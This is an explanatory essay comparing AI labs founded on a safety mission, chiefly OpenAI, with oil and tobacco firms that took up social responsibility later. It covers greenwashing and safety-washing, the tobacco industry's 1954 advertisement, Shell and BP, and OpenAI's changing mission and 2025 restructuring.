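# Safety as a founding mission and corporate responsibility adopted under public pressure

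## What separates a company founded on safety from one that adopted responsibility later?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American artificial intelligence (AI) companies founded in 2015 and 2021 respectively. Before either had anything to sell, its founders wrote safety, or benefit to humanity, into its founding documents as its reason to exist. A *mission-founded lab* is an AI developer with this kind of origin. Most companies that speak of social responsibility adopted it later. Oil and tobacco firms, for example, sold their products for decades before launching responsibility campaigns, largely in response to criticism of those products.

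Critics now accuse the labs of sounding better than they behave, a charge environmentalists have long made against oil firms. The terms used in this dispute come from environmental campaigning, business ethics and company law.

### Greenwashing and safety-washing

Greenwashing means misleading people into thinking that a company or product is better for the environment than it is. The field biologist Jay Westerveld coined the word in 1986 in an essay about hotels, whose signs asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake while the hotels saved on laundry. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines a greenwashing firm as one that performs poorly on the environment and communicates positively about that performance. Its company-level example is General Electric, which advertised its environmental work in the "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new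 federal clean-air requirements. Its product-level example is ten LG refrigerator models that carried the Energy Star label, a government-backed mark of efficiency, although their energy figures were wrong and they fell short of the standard.

That definition does not mention intent, and neither do most others. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 journal articles and found that only 11.1% mention intent explicitly. This does not prove that scholars agree intent is unnecessary. Some reserve the word for deliberate deception, while others allow that greenwashing can come from honest mistakes or incomplete information. About a third of the definitions use the word "misleading", which leaves open whether the company meant to mislead. Koch and Denner's own definition is based on a discrepancy between what an organisation communicates and what it practises,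 produced by false, vague, irrelevant or selective information. Under that definition, a company founded on safety can greenwash even if its founders and staff sincerely believe what it says.

Safety-washing, the same idea applied to AI, means presenting an AI developer's work or conduct as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, to name something he thought had already begun. He compared it to a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, which the oil company Chevron maintains at little cost and has featured in television advertisements worth many millions. He traced the spending claim to a single book hostile to Chevron and warned that it might be misleading. The term may be older than the post, since one commenter recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

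A second post, *Beware safety-washing*, followed in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Its author, who claimed no expertise, had drafted it before noticing Scholl's. The post defines safety-washing to cover false claims that a product or practice is safe and false claims that safety is a big priority for the company. The methods it lists include choosing whichever approach to safety is convenient and setting up a safety team that appears in the press but has little power. A footnote cites a magazine article on "ethics washing" that ranks companies from those that do it out of ignorance, through those whose good motives slipped, to those that brazenly lie.

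*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word, but more narrowly, to mean passing off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. The researchers gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then checked how closely results on supposed safety tests followed that score. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions used to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability; the researchers count anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its score on such a test rise, and announce progress on safety, perhaps sincerely.

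That finding points to a weakness in the analogy with greenwashing. Anyone with the data can count an oil company's emissions, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the safety of an AI developer, and Ren and colleagues describe the whole field as poorly defined and inconsistently measured. An accusation of safety-washing may then amount to a disagreement about which dangers count as safety problems. A researcher who finds talk of human extinction far-fetched, and who works on biased or hateful output instead, considers this safety work, while a critic who fears extinction may think it replaces safety work with something else.

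### Responsibility before and after an accusation

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does, or says it does, for society beyond what law and profit require. The American department store Macy's gave money to an orphan asylum in 1875, and by 1887 its accounts listed charitable gifts under "Miscellaneous Expenses". Official definitions have since broadened. The European Commission's earlier definition stressed voluntary action, but its *A renewed EU strategy 2011-14 for Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011) defines CSR as "the responsibility of enterprises for their impacts on society".

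The same strategy distinguishes enterprises whose primary purpose is explicitly social or environmental, which reinvest their profits for that purpose and whose internal organisation reflects it. The European Commission gave such businesses a separate programme. A mission-founded lab fits neither category neatly. Like a social business, it states a public purpose as its reason to exist, but it also raises capital from investors who hope for a return.

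Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is proactive when a company takes it up before any harm or criticism is public, and reactive when the company takes it up in response to harm or criticism. In 2011, Groza, Pronschinske and Walker's *Perceived Organizational Motives and Consumer Responses to Proactive and Reactive CSR* tested this distinction with two versions of an article about a fictitious food company. In one version, the company voluntarily gave money to remedy an environmental problem. In the other, it was responding to a problem it had caused.

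After its founding, an organisation may undergo mission drift, in which its actions gradually move away from its stated purpose without any decision to abandon it. For example, a bank founded to make small loans to poor farmers might find that larger loans to shopkeepers cost less to administer. Its loan officers might then lend more to shopkeepers each year until the bank has hardly any farmers left as customers, though nobody voted for that change. Strategic compromise means knowingly giving up part of a commitment in the belief that this serves the mission better overall. The bank would be making such a compromise if its board chose to lend to shopkeepers in order to subsidise the farmers.

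Founders can protect a company's purpose by forming a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

Proponents of this contrast point to the order of events. Oil and tobacco companies were already selling harmful products when they began their responsibility campaigns. Because the campaigns were a defence, a gap between a company's words and its conduct looks like deception. OpenAI and Anthropic set out their purpose and made their promises before they had products to defend, so proponents argue that a gap that opens years later must have another explanation, such as drift or a compromise forced by competition.

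Delmas and Burbano's classification of firms helps distinguish the two kinds of company, though they did not apply it to AI. They sort firms by performance (good or bad) and by communication (vocal or silent), and describe two ways a firm can come to greenwash. A silent firm with a bad record can start to talk, as the oil company does, or a vocal firm with a good record can let its performance slip, as the lab does. Delmas and Burbano then treat performance as fixed and analyse only why firms with bad records start talking, because, they argue, a company can change its communications faster than its conduct. Their account of causes therefore fits the company that adopted responsibility later, but explaining the lab's case requires research on why organisations depart from their missions.

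The diagram also fits the labs only loosely at the starting point, because it places the slipping firm among good performers. A lab without a product has intentions but no record of safe or unsafe products, so its later conduct may show what its promise was worth from the start.

### Timing, motive and how far a promise binds

The contrast runs together three things: when a company made its commitment, why it made it, and how far the commitment binds.

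Timing looks like the easiest difference to establish because documents are dated. But the usual definition of proactive CSR measures timing from when consumers hear bad news, not from when the company learns of the harm. A firm would therefore count as proactive if its own scientists found a danger and it launched a campaign before the newspapers heard of it. An early founding date also doesn't make every later promise early, since a lab that has had a mission from its first day can still write a particular policy in the week after a scandal.

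Motive is harder to establish, since outsiders can only infer it. Researchers call the motive that an observer assigns to an act an *attribution*, and Groza and colleagues use three: the company believes in the cause (values), it expects to gain (strategy), or others have pushed it (stakeholder pressure). The students in their experiment rated the proactive version as both more values-driven and more strategic than the reactive one. These ratings cannot establish what a real company's managers want, but they do show that people need not treat values and strategy as opposites. Similarly, Scholl is sure that some of the people who put up the hotel signs sincerely care, but he suspects that hotels would care less about water if utilities cost less.

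Companies also differ in how far their promises bind them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws on earlier scholarship to describe ethics-washing as the condition in which ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. Such a company has pages of values and principles, but product plans, release cycles and partnerships shape its decisions. Testing for ethics-washing requires a *founding commitment*, meaning a specific promise in a charter, policy or legal document against which later conduct can be checked. It also requires knowing who can alter the promise and who can enforce it. The two greenwashing cases above differ in whether there was a specific promise to check. The LG refrigerators had to meet a published standard, so measurement could show that they failed it. General Electric's "Ecomagination" was a campaign, and the company's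 lobbying broke no term of it.

The invented cases below show how the three can come apart.

| Case | When | Why | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up publishes safety principles before it has a product, because they attract staff and investors | Early | Strategy | Hardly: management can delete them |
| Founders who fear a technology write its safe use into the company's legal purpose | Early | Values | Partly: directors must weigh the purpose, but they judge how |
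| After an accident, a new chief executive decides that the critics were right and signs a contract for outside audits | Late | Values | Firmly, while the contract lasts |
| A manufacturer accepts limits on its advertising to settle a lawsuit | Late | Outside pressure | Firmly: a court can enforce them |

The manufacturer in the last row has the least admirable motive but is among the most tightly constrained. Someone who cares mainly about what companies do might prefer it to those listed above it with sincere founders.

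The three variables are related. Economists use the term *costly signal* for an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not find it worthwhile. A binding promise is such a signal, so it is some evidence of motive. However, a company that promises restraint before it has customers gives up no revenue that day, whereas an established company making the same promise may have to withdraw a product that sells. Whether the new company's founders or their successors will keep the promise becomes clear only later, when doing so means delaying a release or turning down a contract.

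### What the comparison leaves open

"Drift" and "safety-washing" can both describe a gap between a mission-founded lab's safety claims and its conduct. Drift refers to how the conduct changed, while safety-washing concerns what the company tells others about that conduct. A lab that drifts can avoid safety-washing by openly revising its claims. If it leaves the old claims in place, it is safety-washing under any definition that does not require intent to deceive. Judging a case therefore requires records of both what the lab did and what it continued to tell the public, as well as a decision about how much weight to give intent.

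Founders' sincere promises can make exposure easier or harder. Exposure here means making a gap between a company's claims and its conduct publicly known and believed, whether or not a penalty or forced change follows. Loud promises can make a company an easier target. Delmas and Burbano describe how campaigners against ocean pollution from salmon farms targeted the supermarket chain Safeway, which sold farmed salmon, because it had proclaimed itself a good environmentalist. Their newspaper advertisement was headed "Ingredients for Extinction", a play on Safeway's slogan, "Ingredients for Life". Founders who publish a charter give critics much more text to use than a slogan does. But people who believe the founders meant well may see the same gap as an honest difficulty, and the employees best placed to report it may be the ones who believe this most strongly.

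## How and when did oil and tobacco companies take up responsibility?

The argument for judging OpenAI and Anthropic differently from oil and tobacco companies assumes that the older industries took up responsibility late and in self-defence. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal papers, which makes their self-defence easy to document. It is harder to show that the two industries acted late, because American cigarette makers made their first big promise near the start of the public dispute over smoking and cancer, and the oil company BP accepted the risk of climate change before its rivals did.

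### The "Frank Statement" of 1954

On 4 January 1954, the American tobacco industry ran a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. According to *TIRC Announced*, which reproduces the advertisement, 14 companies and trade associations sponsored it and hoped to reach about 43 million people.

Cancer research prompted the tobacco industry's advertisement. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but Wynder later recalled that their paper seemed to have no lasting impact. In 1953 he published a second study, and the advertisement's sponsors opened by complaining of the "wide publicity" given to experiments on mice. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, by the historian Allan Brandt, describes how the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had already begun working for the industry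 in 1953. A document from the firm's files that year describes the task: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

The sponsors said they put people's health above "every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to pay for research through a new joint committee, headed by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". They also said they believed their products were not harmful to health. In a speech that year, a vice president of Philip Morris said that if the company had any thought that it was harming its customers, "we would stop business tomorrow".

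The tobacco companies all kept selling cigarettes, and they publicly maintained until 1999 that nobody had proved smoking harmful. Yet in 1953 a chemist at RJ Reynolds had surveyed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link with lung cancer. By 1958 the industry's trade body was claiming to spend millions on research, but in a 1989 survey of scientists it funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Companies also promoted filtered and low-tar cigarettes as a technical fix. These gained market share, but their milder smoke was easier to inhale, which cancelled any benefit.

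The tobacco executives who signed the advertisement were defending their business, but some may also have believed what they said about their products, at least at first. A lawyer who represented the industry recalled that many of its officials in 1953 considered the cancer claims unfounded and expected science to refute them. That belief became a weaker excuse with each year that their own scientists told them otherwise.

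The sponsors made their promise early in the argument over whether cigarettes were killing people, though the companies had already sold them for decades. A study group called smoking an important health hazard only in 1957, and the US Surgeon General's committee did not issue its landmark report until 1964. In January 1954, 41% of Americans polled by Gallup said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* records a dip of about 6% in cigarette consumption that year, but consumption soon recovered.

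### Philip Morris and British American Tobacco in the 1990s

*Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2012) describes the 1954 advertisement as a response to critics and dates the industry's concerted CSR campaigns to decades later. Those later campaigns fit the usual picture of tobacco companies taking up responsibility under public pressure much better. By the late 1990s the companies faced whistleblowers, congressional hearings and lawsuits from many states. In 1997 Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was "addictive" under some definitions, though it still disputed those definitions. In 1998 it and three competitors settled with 46 states for US$206 billion over 25 years (*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*).

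Philip Morris launched its campaign in 1999 under the internal name PM21. In confidential papers quoted by Dorfman and colleagues, the company described its aim as "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris". It ran advertisements about its gifts to the arts and to charities working on homelessness and domestic abuse. *Working to make an image* (Szczypka, Wakefield and colleagues, 2007) used television ratings from the 75 largest American media markets to estimate how often people saw them. The first series, "Working to Make a Difference", reached the average household more than five times a month for 27 months, or about 145 times in all. A second series, on the legal settlement, reached the average household about ten times a month for three months in 2000.

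Philip Morris gave money to shelters and theatres, which presumably put it to use, but the gifts did not change what the company sold. In the early 1990s its top executives had seriously discussed leaving the tobacco business, partly because campaigners had changed the social climate around smoking, but they decided to improve the company's image instead. *Altria Means Tobacco* (Smith and Malone, 2003) traced the company's new name, The Altria Group, to plans more than a decade old. The public campaign came late, but managers had started preparing for it well before the settlement.

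Philip Morris also set up a Youth Smoking Prevention department in 1998. In *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) studied company papers from 1998 to 2005 and found that concern about regulation drove the company's interest in youth smoking prevention. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of lessons from tobacco control, such programmes either had no effect or increased youth smoking.

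British American Tobacco (BAT) came to corporate social responsibility (CSR) through its charitable giving. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, it donated to a wide range of causes without much of a plan. In the early 1990s, according to *Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy*, its staff grew worried about public smoking restrictions and the anti-globalisation movement, and began to value donations for the political influence that a good reputation could bring. BAT started work on a broader CSR strategy in the spring of 1997 and later published social reports on its own conduct. In December 2000, it announced a gift of £3.8 million to the University of Nottingham for a centre to study CSR. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2011) concluded from the industry's documents that CSR policies can give companies access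 to policymakers at the highest level.

Tobacco companies still use social responsibility programmes to resist regulation. After Ethiopia introduced strict tobacco laws in 2019 and 2020, the country's main cigarette manufacturer funded postgraduate scholarships and community projects. Mengesha, Brolan and Gartner (2023), in *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*, counted these among the company's attempts to undermine the laws.

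### Shell after the crises of 1995

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace's protests led to a consumer boycott, and within weeks Shell had lost a significant share of its market in Central Europe, according to the business school IMD's *Brent Spar platform controversy (B)*. In November the Nigerian military government executed nine Ogoni men, including Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had campaigned against the oil industry's damage to Ogoni land. Critics held Shell partly responsible for the executions because of its influence with that government.

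Shell was already using the language of responsibility in the 1970s, when it published its General Business Principles. Few companies had anything similar at the time. After 1995 it revised the principles and opened talks with critics, including Amnesty International. It set up a Social Responsibility Committee to review its policies in 1997 and launched an advertising campaign called "Profits & Principles" in 1999. Climate Files' *1999 Shell Report "Listening and Responding"* links the campaign to Brent Spar, Saro-Wiwa's death and a bribery scandal in Nigeria, and quotes Shell's stated goal that "the inwardly focused Shell must become a thing of the past".

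Oil & Gas Journal's *How petroleum firms can shine in ethics debates* quotes Shell's explanation for revising its principles. Shell wrote that the executions had shaken everyone and that it had been "ill-prepared for the public reaction" over Brent Spar. It also believed it had "acted honorably". On this account, Shell's mistake was misjudging how people would respond, which is an odd reason for a company to rewrite its principles unless the main problem is reputation.

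CorpWatch's *Earth Day 2000 Greenwash Sweepstakes* mocked Shell's "Johnny-come-lately devotion" to human rights and its continued search for oil. A decade later, *Shell in the Niger Delta* (2010), a report by the Ecumenical Council for Corporate Responsibility, still found severe pollution and poor treatment of local communities. According to a summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Shell's own principles, "if rigorously implemented", would go some way towards meeting the concerns raised in the report. Shell had adopted these principles early and revised them under pressure, but they did not constrain its Nigerian operations enough either before or after the revision.

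### BP's climate speech and its retreat

BP is the strongest evidence that oil companies did not always take up responsibility late. On 19 May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, gave his *Climate Change Speech* at Stanford University. In the version printed as *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says* (1997), he argued that companies should consider climate policy before the link with greenhouse gases was conclusively proved, "when the possibility cannot be discounted" and society takes it seriously. Browne treated uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas the tobacco companies had used the same kind of uncertainty in 1954 to reassure their customers.

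John Browne, BP's chief executive, was the first head of an oil and gas company to acknowledge climate change and say that his company should do something about it, according to Devex, a news site on international development. No scandal comparable to Brent Spar had forced him to speak. In *A fractured future* (2013), Browne recalled that other chief executives asked whether he had "lost the plot" and that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, accused BP of "leaving the church". Some environmental groups called his stance greenwash.

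BP also made a promise that others could check, to cut greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations. Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases* reports that BP met its first targets eight years early. Environmental Defense was BP's partner in a climate programme, so it is not a neutral source, but a dated target met ahead of schedule is more than the tobacco companies ever offered. The targets left out the fuel BP's customers burned, which was an important limit. BP announced an effort to address emissions from its products only later.

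Browne's motive is unclear. He told his audience that it would be "unwise and potentially dangerous to ignore the mounting concern", a line quoted in The Ecologist's *When a BP boss finally called for action on climate change*. He did not claim to be ahead of public opinion, and may have acted out of conscience, foresight or a wish to get on the right side of future regulators. *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for Action on Climate Change*, published by the climate campaigning site DeSmog, reports that Peter Walters, an earlier head of BP, doubted Browne's sincerity and pointed to his closeness to Tony Blair, the new British prime minister. It also notes that Walters rejects the mainstream science, which makes him a poor judge of why someone else might accept it.

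In 2000 BP rebranded itself with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". Petroleum remained its main business, so the slogan implied a much larger change than the emissions target did. The company came closer to acting on the slogan in 2020, when Bernard Looney, then chief executive, began a plan to shrink its fossil fuel assets and move into low-carbon energy.

That plan did not last. BP's shares lagged behind those of its rivals, and the activist hedge fund Elliott took a stake. On 26 February 2025 BP announced a "reset". Rigzone's *Women Take Helm of BP* reports that BP would invest about $10 billion a year in oil and gas and $1.5–2 billion in the energy transition. The transition figure was about $5 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters, less than BP had previously planned. BP also planned to raise production to 2.3–2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2030.

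The retreat continued under Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026. By then BP had cut billions of dollars from planned renewable projects and promised to sell $20 billion of assets by 2027 (Kelly, *BP names Carol Howle as deputy CEO, to oversee portfolio review, strategy*, 2026). From July, BP moved solar and offshore wind into a technology department. Li interpreted this as sidelining them, in a Chinese report on BP's return to the "oil and gas era" (2026). That month O'Neill told investors to expect the sale of Lightsource BP, the company's solar business (The Irish Times, *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline*, 2026). In October BP said it would update its strategy in December (Morningstar, *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens*, 2026).

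BP's managers chose to spend less on wind and more on oil and announced it publicly, so neither "drift" nor "greenwashing" describes the change. The charge of greenwashing is stronger for the earlier years, when BP's business fell far short of its slogan. BP's history also shows that an early promise does little to protect a commitment when shareholders later want it dropped.

### Why motive and timing need separate tests

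A company can take up responsibility late in the life of its business, late in a public dispute, or later than its rivals. The 1954 advertisement came late only in the life of the business. Philip Morris's image campaign came late in both the business and the dispute, after decades of accusations. Browne spoke after BP had sold oil for most of a century and after climate change had become a public issue, but before his competitors did.

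The evidence on motive is stronger for some companies than for others. Hill & Knowlton's papers show tobacco companies protecting themselves early on, and the PM21 documents show the same motive much later. Shell's own explanation also suggests self-protection. For BP, outsiders have mainly Browne's word and his critics' suspicions, so calling his speech defensive is an inference.

Soft drink makers also defended themselves early. Dorfman and colleagues found that Coca-Cola and PepsiCo launched large responsibility campaigns soon after health experts began to link soda with obesity, a much faster response than the tobacco companies'. PepsiCo paid for its $20 million community grants programme from its marketing budget, and one of its marketing officers said openly that doing good could "help the bottom line". The researchers inferred that the companies also wanted to prevent regulation because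 their methods resembled the tobacco industry's, but had no internal papers to confirm this. If they are right, a company that expects an attack has good reason to make promises before the public has made up its mind.

An AI developer therefore earns little credit merely for speaking about safety before most of its critics did, since tobacco companies nearly did the same in 1954. OpenAI and Anthropic still differ from these companies because they had no product to defend when they made their first promises.

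## What did OpenAI promise at its founding, and what became of it?

OpenAI made its first promises in December 2015, seven years before it released ChatGPT. Most were statements of intent that its managers could drop without anyone's approval, and they dropped several. Its non-profit status was legally binding, however, and when OpenAI tried to give up most of that status in 2024, two state attorneys general made it keep part of it.

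### The 2015 announcement and the 2018 Charter

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever directed research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The funders had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

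Two copies of OpenAI's founding announcement differ by one word. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release the day it was released, and in that version OpenAI wants AI spread as widely "as is possible safely". The page now on OpenAI's website has the same sentence without "safely". OpenAI may have edited the page later, or the press release and the web page may have differed from the start.

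OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a duty to act in someone else's interest. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

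This stop-and-assist clause is the most unusual promise in OpenAI's founding texts. It is also one of the hardest to check, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI.

OpenAI also warned in the Charter of much that happened later. It wrote that it would need "substantial resources", that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, and that it expected to publish less as safety concerns grew. The Charter therefore gives little support to critics who accuse OpenAI of becoming secretive, though they can cite the 2015 announcement.

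### Which promises were legally binding

OpenAI's legal commitments were in its incorporation papers. According to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its articles by then gave its charitable purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and ruled out "the private gain of any person". Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

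The 2015 announcement and the Charter were OpenAI's own statements of policy. They could help an attorney general or a court interpret OpenAI's legal purpose, but a member of the public who thought OpenAI had neglected its duty to humanity had no obvious way to enforce that duty.

### What the founders wanted

Altman pitched the project to Musk as a way to beat Google. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his May 2015 email, which said humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his promise to "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI lab,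 was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Brockman and Sutskever, he worried that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

These messages are better evidence of real worry than a press release because they were private, but they are less reliable because Altman was trying to win over a rich backer. The founders also planned to address the danger of someone else controlling AGI by building it themselves, so the same plan served both their ideals and their ambition.

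The mission also helped with hiring. The 2015 announcement ended its statement of purpose with the hope that this "matters most to the best in the field". When OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, its *Mission* page described them as dedicated to the goal "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

The founders' private view of openness soon differed from their public one. OpenAI had publicly said that it would strongly encourage publication. A few weeks or months later, in a 2016 email quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". The public did not learn of this qualification until OpenAI published its Charter.

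According to OpenAI, its researchers realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. The founders discussed a for-profit company and disagreed with Musk about who would control it. Brockman kept a journal during these talks, and Musk's lawyers later used it in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Fortune (2026) quotes the entries that harmed Brockman most. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman wrote afterwards that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", meaning a for-profit benefit corporation. In another entry, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026), he called it "pretty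 morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. Brockman admitted under questioning that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation. By May 2026 his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Brockman told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The judge thought Brockman's diary entries could be read in several ways, some perhaps innocuous and one that would support a claim of fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The entries date from two years after the founding, so they are weak evidence about 2015. But they suggest that by 2017 Brockman was thinking about the mission, his own fortune and control of the company at the same time,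 and that he knew what an outsider would call a broken assurance.

### The capped-profit company and the Superalignment team

OpenAI took investors' money in 2019 through a new company under the non-profit. It capped what investors could earn and assigned all profit above the caps to the non-profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that the non-profit still managed the whole business, that its mission still ranked above profit, and that it alone would govern AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI.

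OpenAI openly compromised, giving up some of its freedom from "a need to generate financial return" because it thought the mission needed the money. The non-profit's power was tested in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days.

In July 2023 OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that other research groups would carry on the work. Outsiders could not check whether the team received its 20%, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its compute.

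### The mission in nine tax filings

American non-profits describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Filing for | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of the need for a financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
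| 2018–2019 | Leaves out the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Leaves out "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI itself, and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology", instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with nothing about safety or financial return |

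Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, lists the mission statements in OpenAI's filings, and the one for 2024 is the first with no reference to safety. The statements for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely", and all the earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI. Gioino reports that the word OpenAI removed had appeared in every earlier filing, but her list shows "safely" only in those two years. The list also has six wordings, which makes five changes, not the six in the title.

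Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profits who first noticed the change, wrote that OpenAI was making profit a higher priority than safety. He argued that it will be hard to hold boards accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". There is some support for this, because the shorter mission OpenAI gave the tax authority in 2024 is nearly word for word the one in its 2018 Charter. But it leaves out the Charter's next sentence, about building "safe and beneficial AGI".

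The deleted clause on money is more telling. In its filings for 2019 to 2023, OpenAI kept describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" while it ran a company that owed returns to investors. That claim was further from OpenAI's conduct than the 2024 filing is. OpenAI could say that the clause described only the non-profit, but the old language clearly remained after the organisation had changed.

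### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that, Gioino reports, would turn the investment into debt unless it became a more conventional company. That December it proposed to hand its whole business to a public benefit corporation, while the non-profit pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to reconsider. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan, subject to conditions. Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, compared the result with what came before:

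| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the non-profit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors; safety and security decisions |
| Does the non-profit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

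The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, even if its risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year and notify the attorney general 21 days before the non-profit consents to any change to the mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone.

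Press accounts of the restructuring often confuse ownership with control. Gioino, for instance, writes that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, "ceded 74% control" because it holds 26% of the company. That 26% is the Foundation's share of the equity, worth about $130 billion at the time, and determines how much it gains if the company does well. Its power to appoint every director comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, and would be the same if it owned 5% of the equity. Under the earlier structure, the non-profit held about 2% of the equity and ran everything, so it now has less authority despite owning a larger share.

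The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors has weaknesses. In October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The Foundation also has a right to extra shares if their price rises tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt its directors to favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

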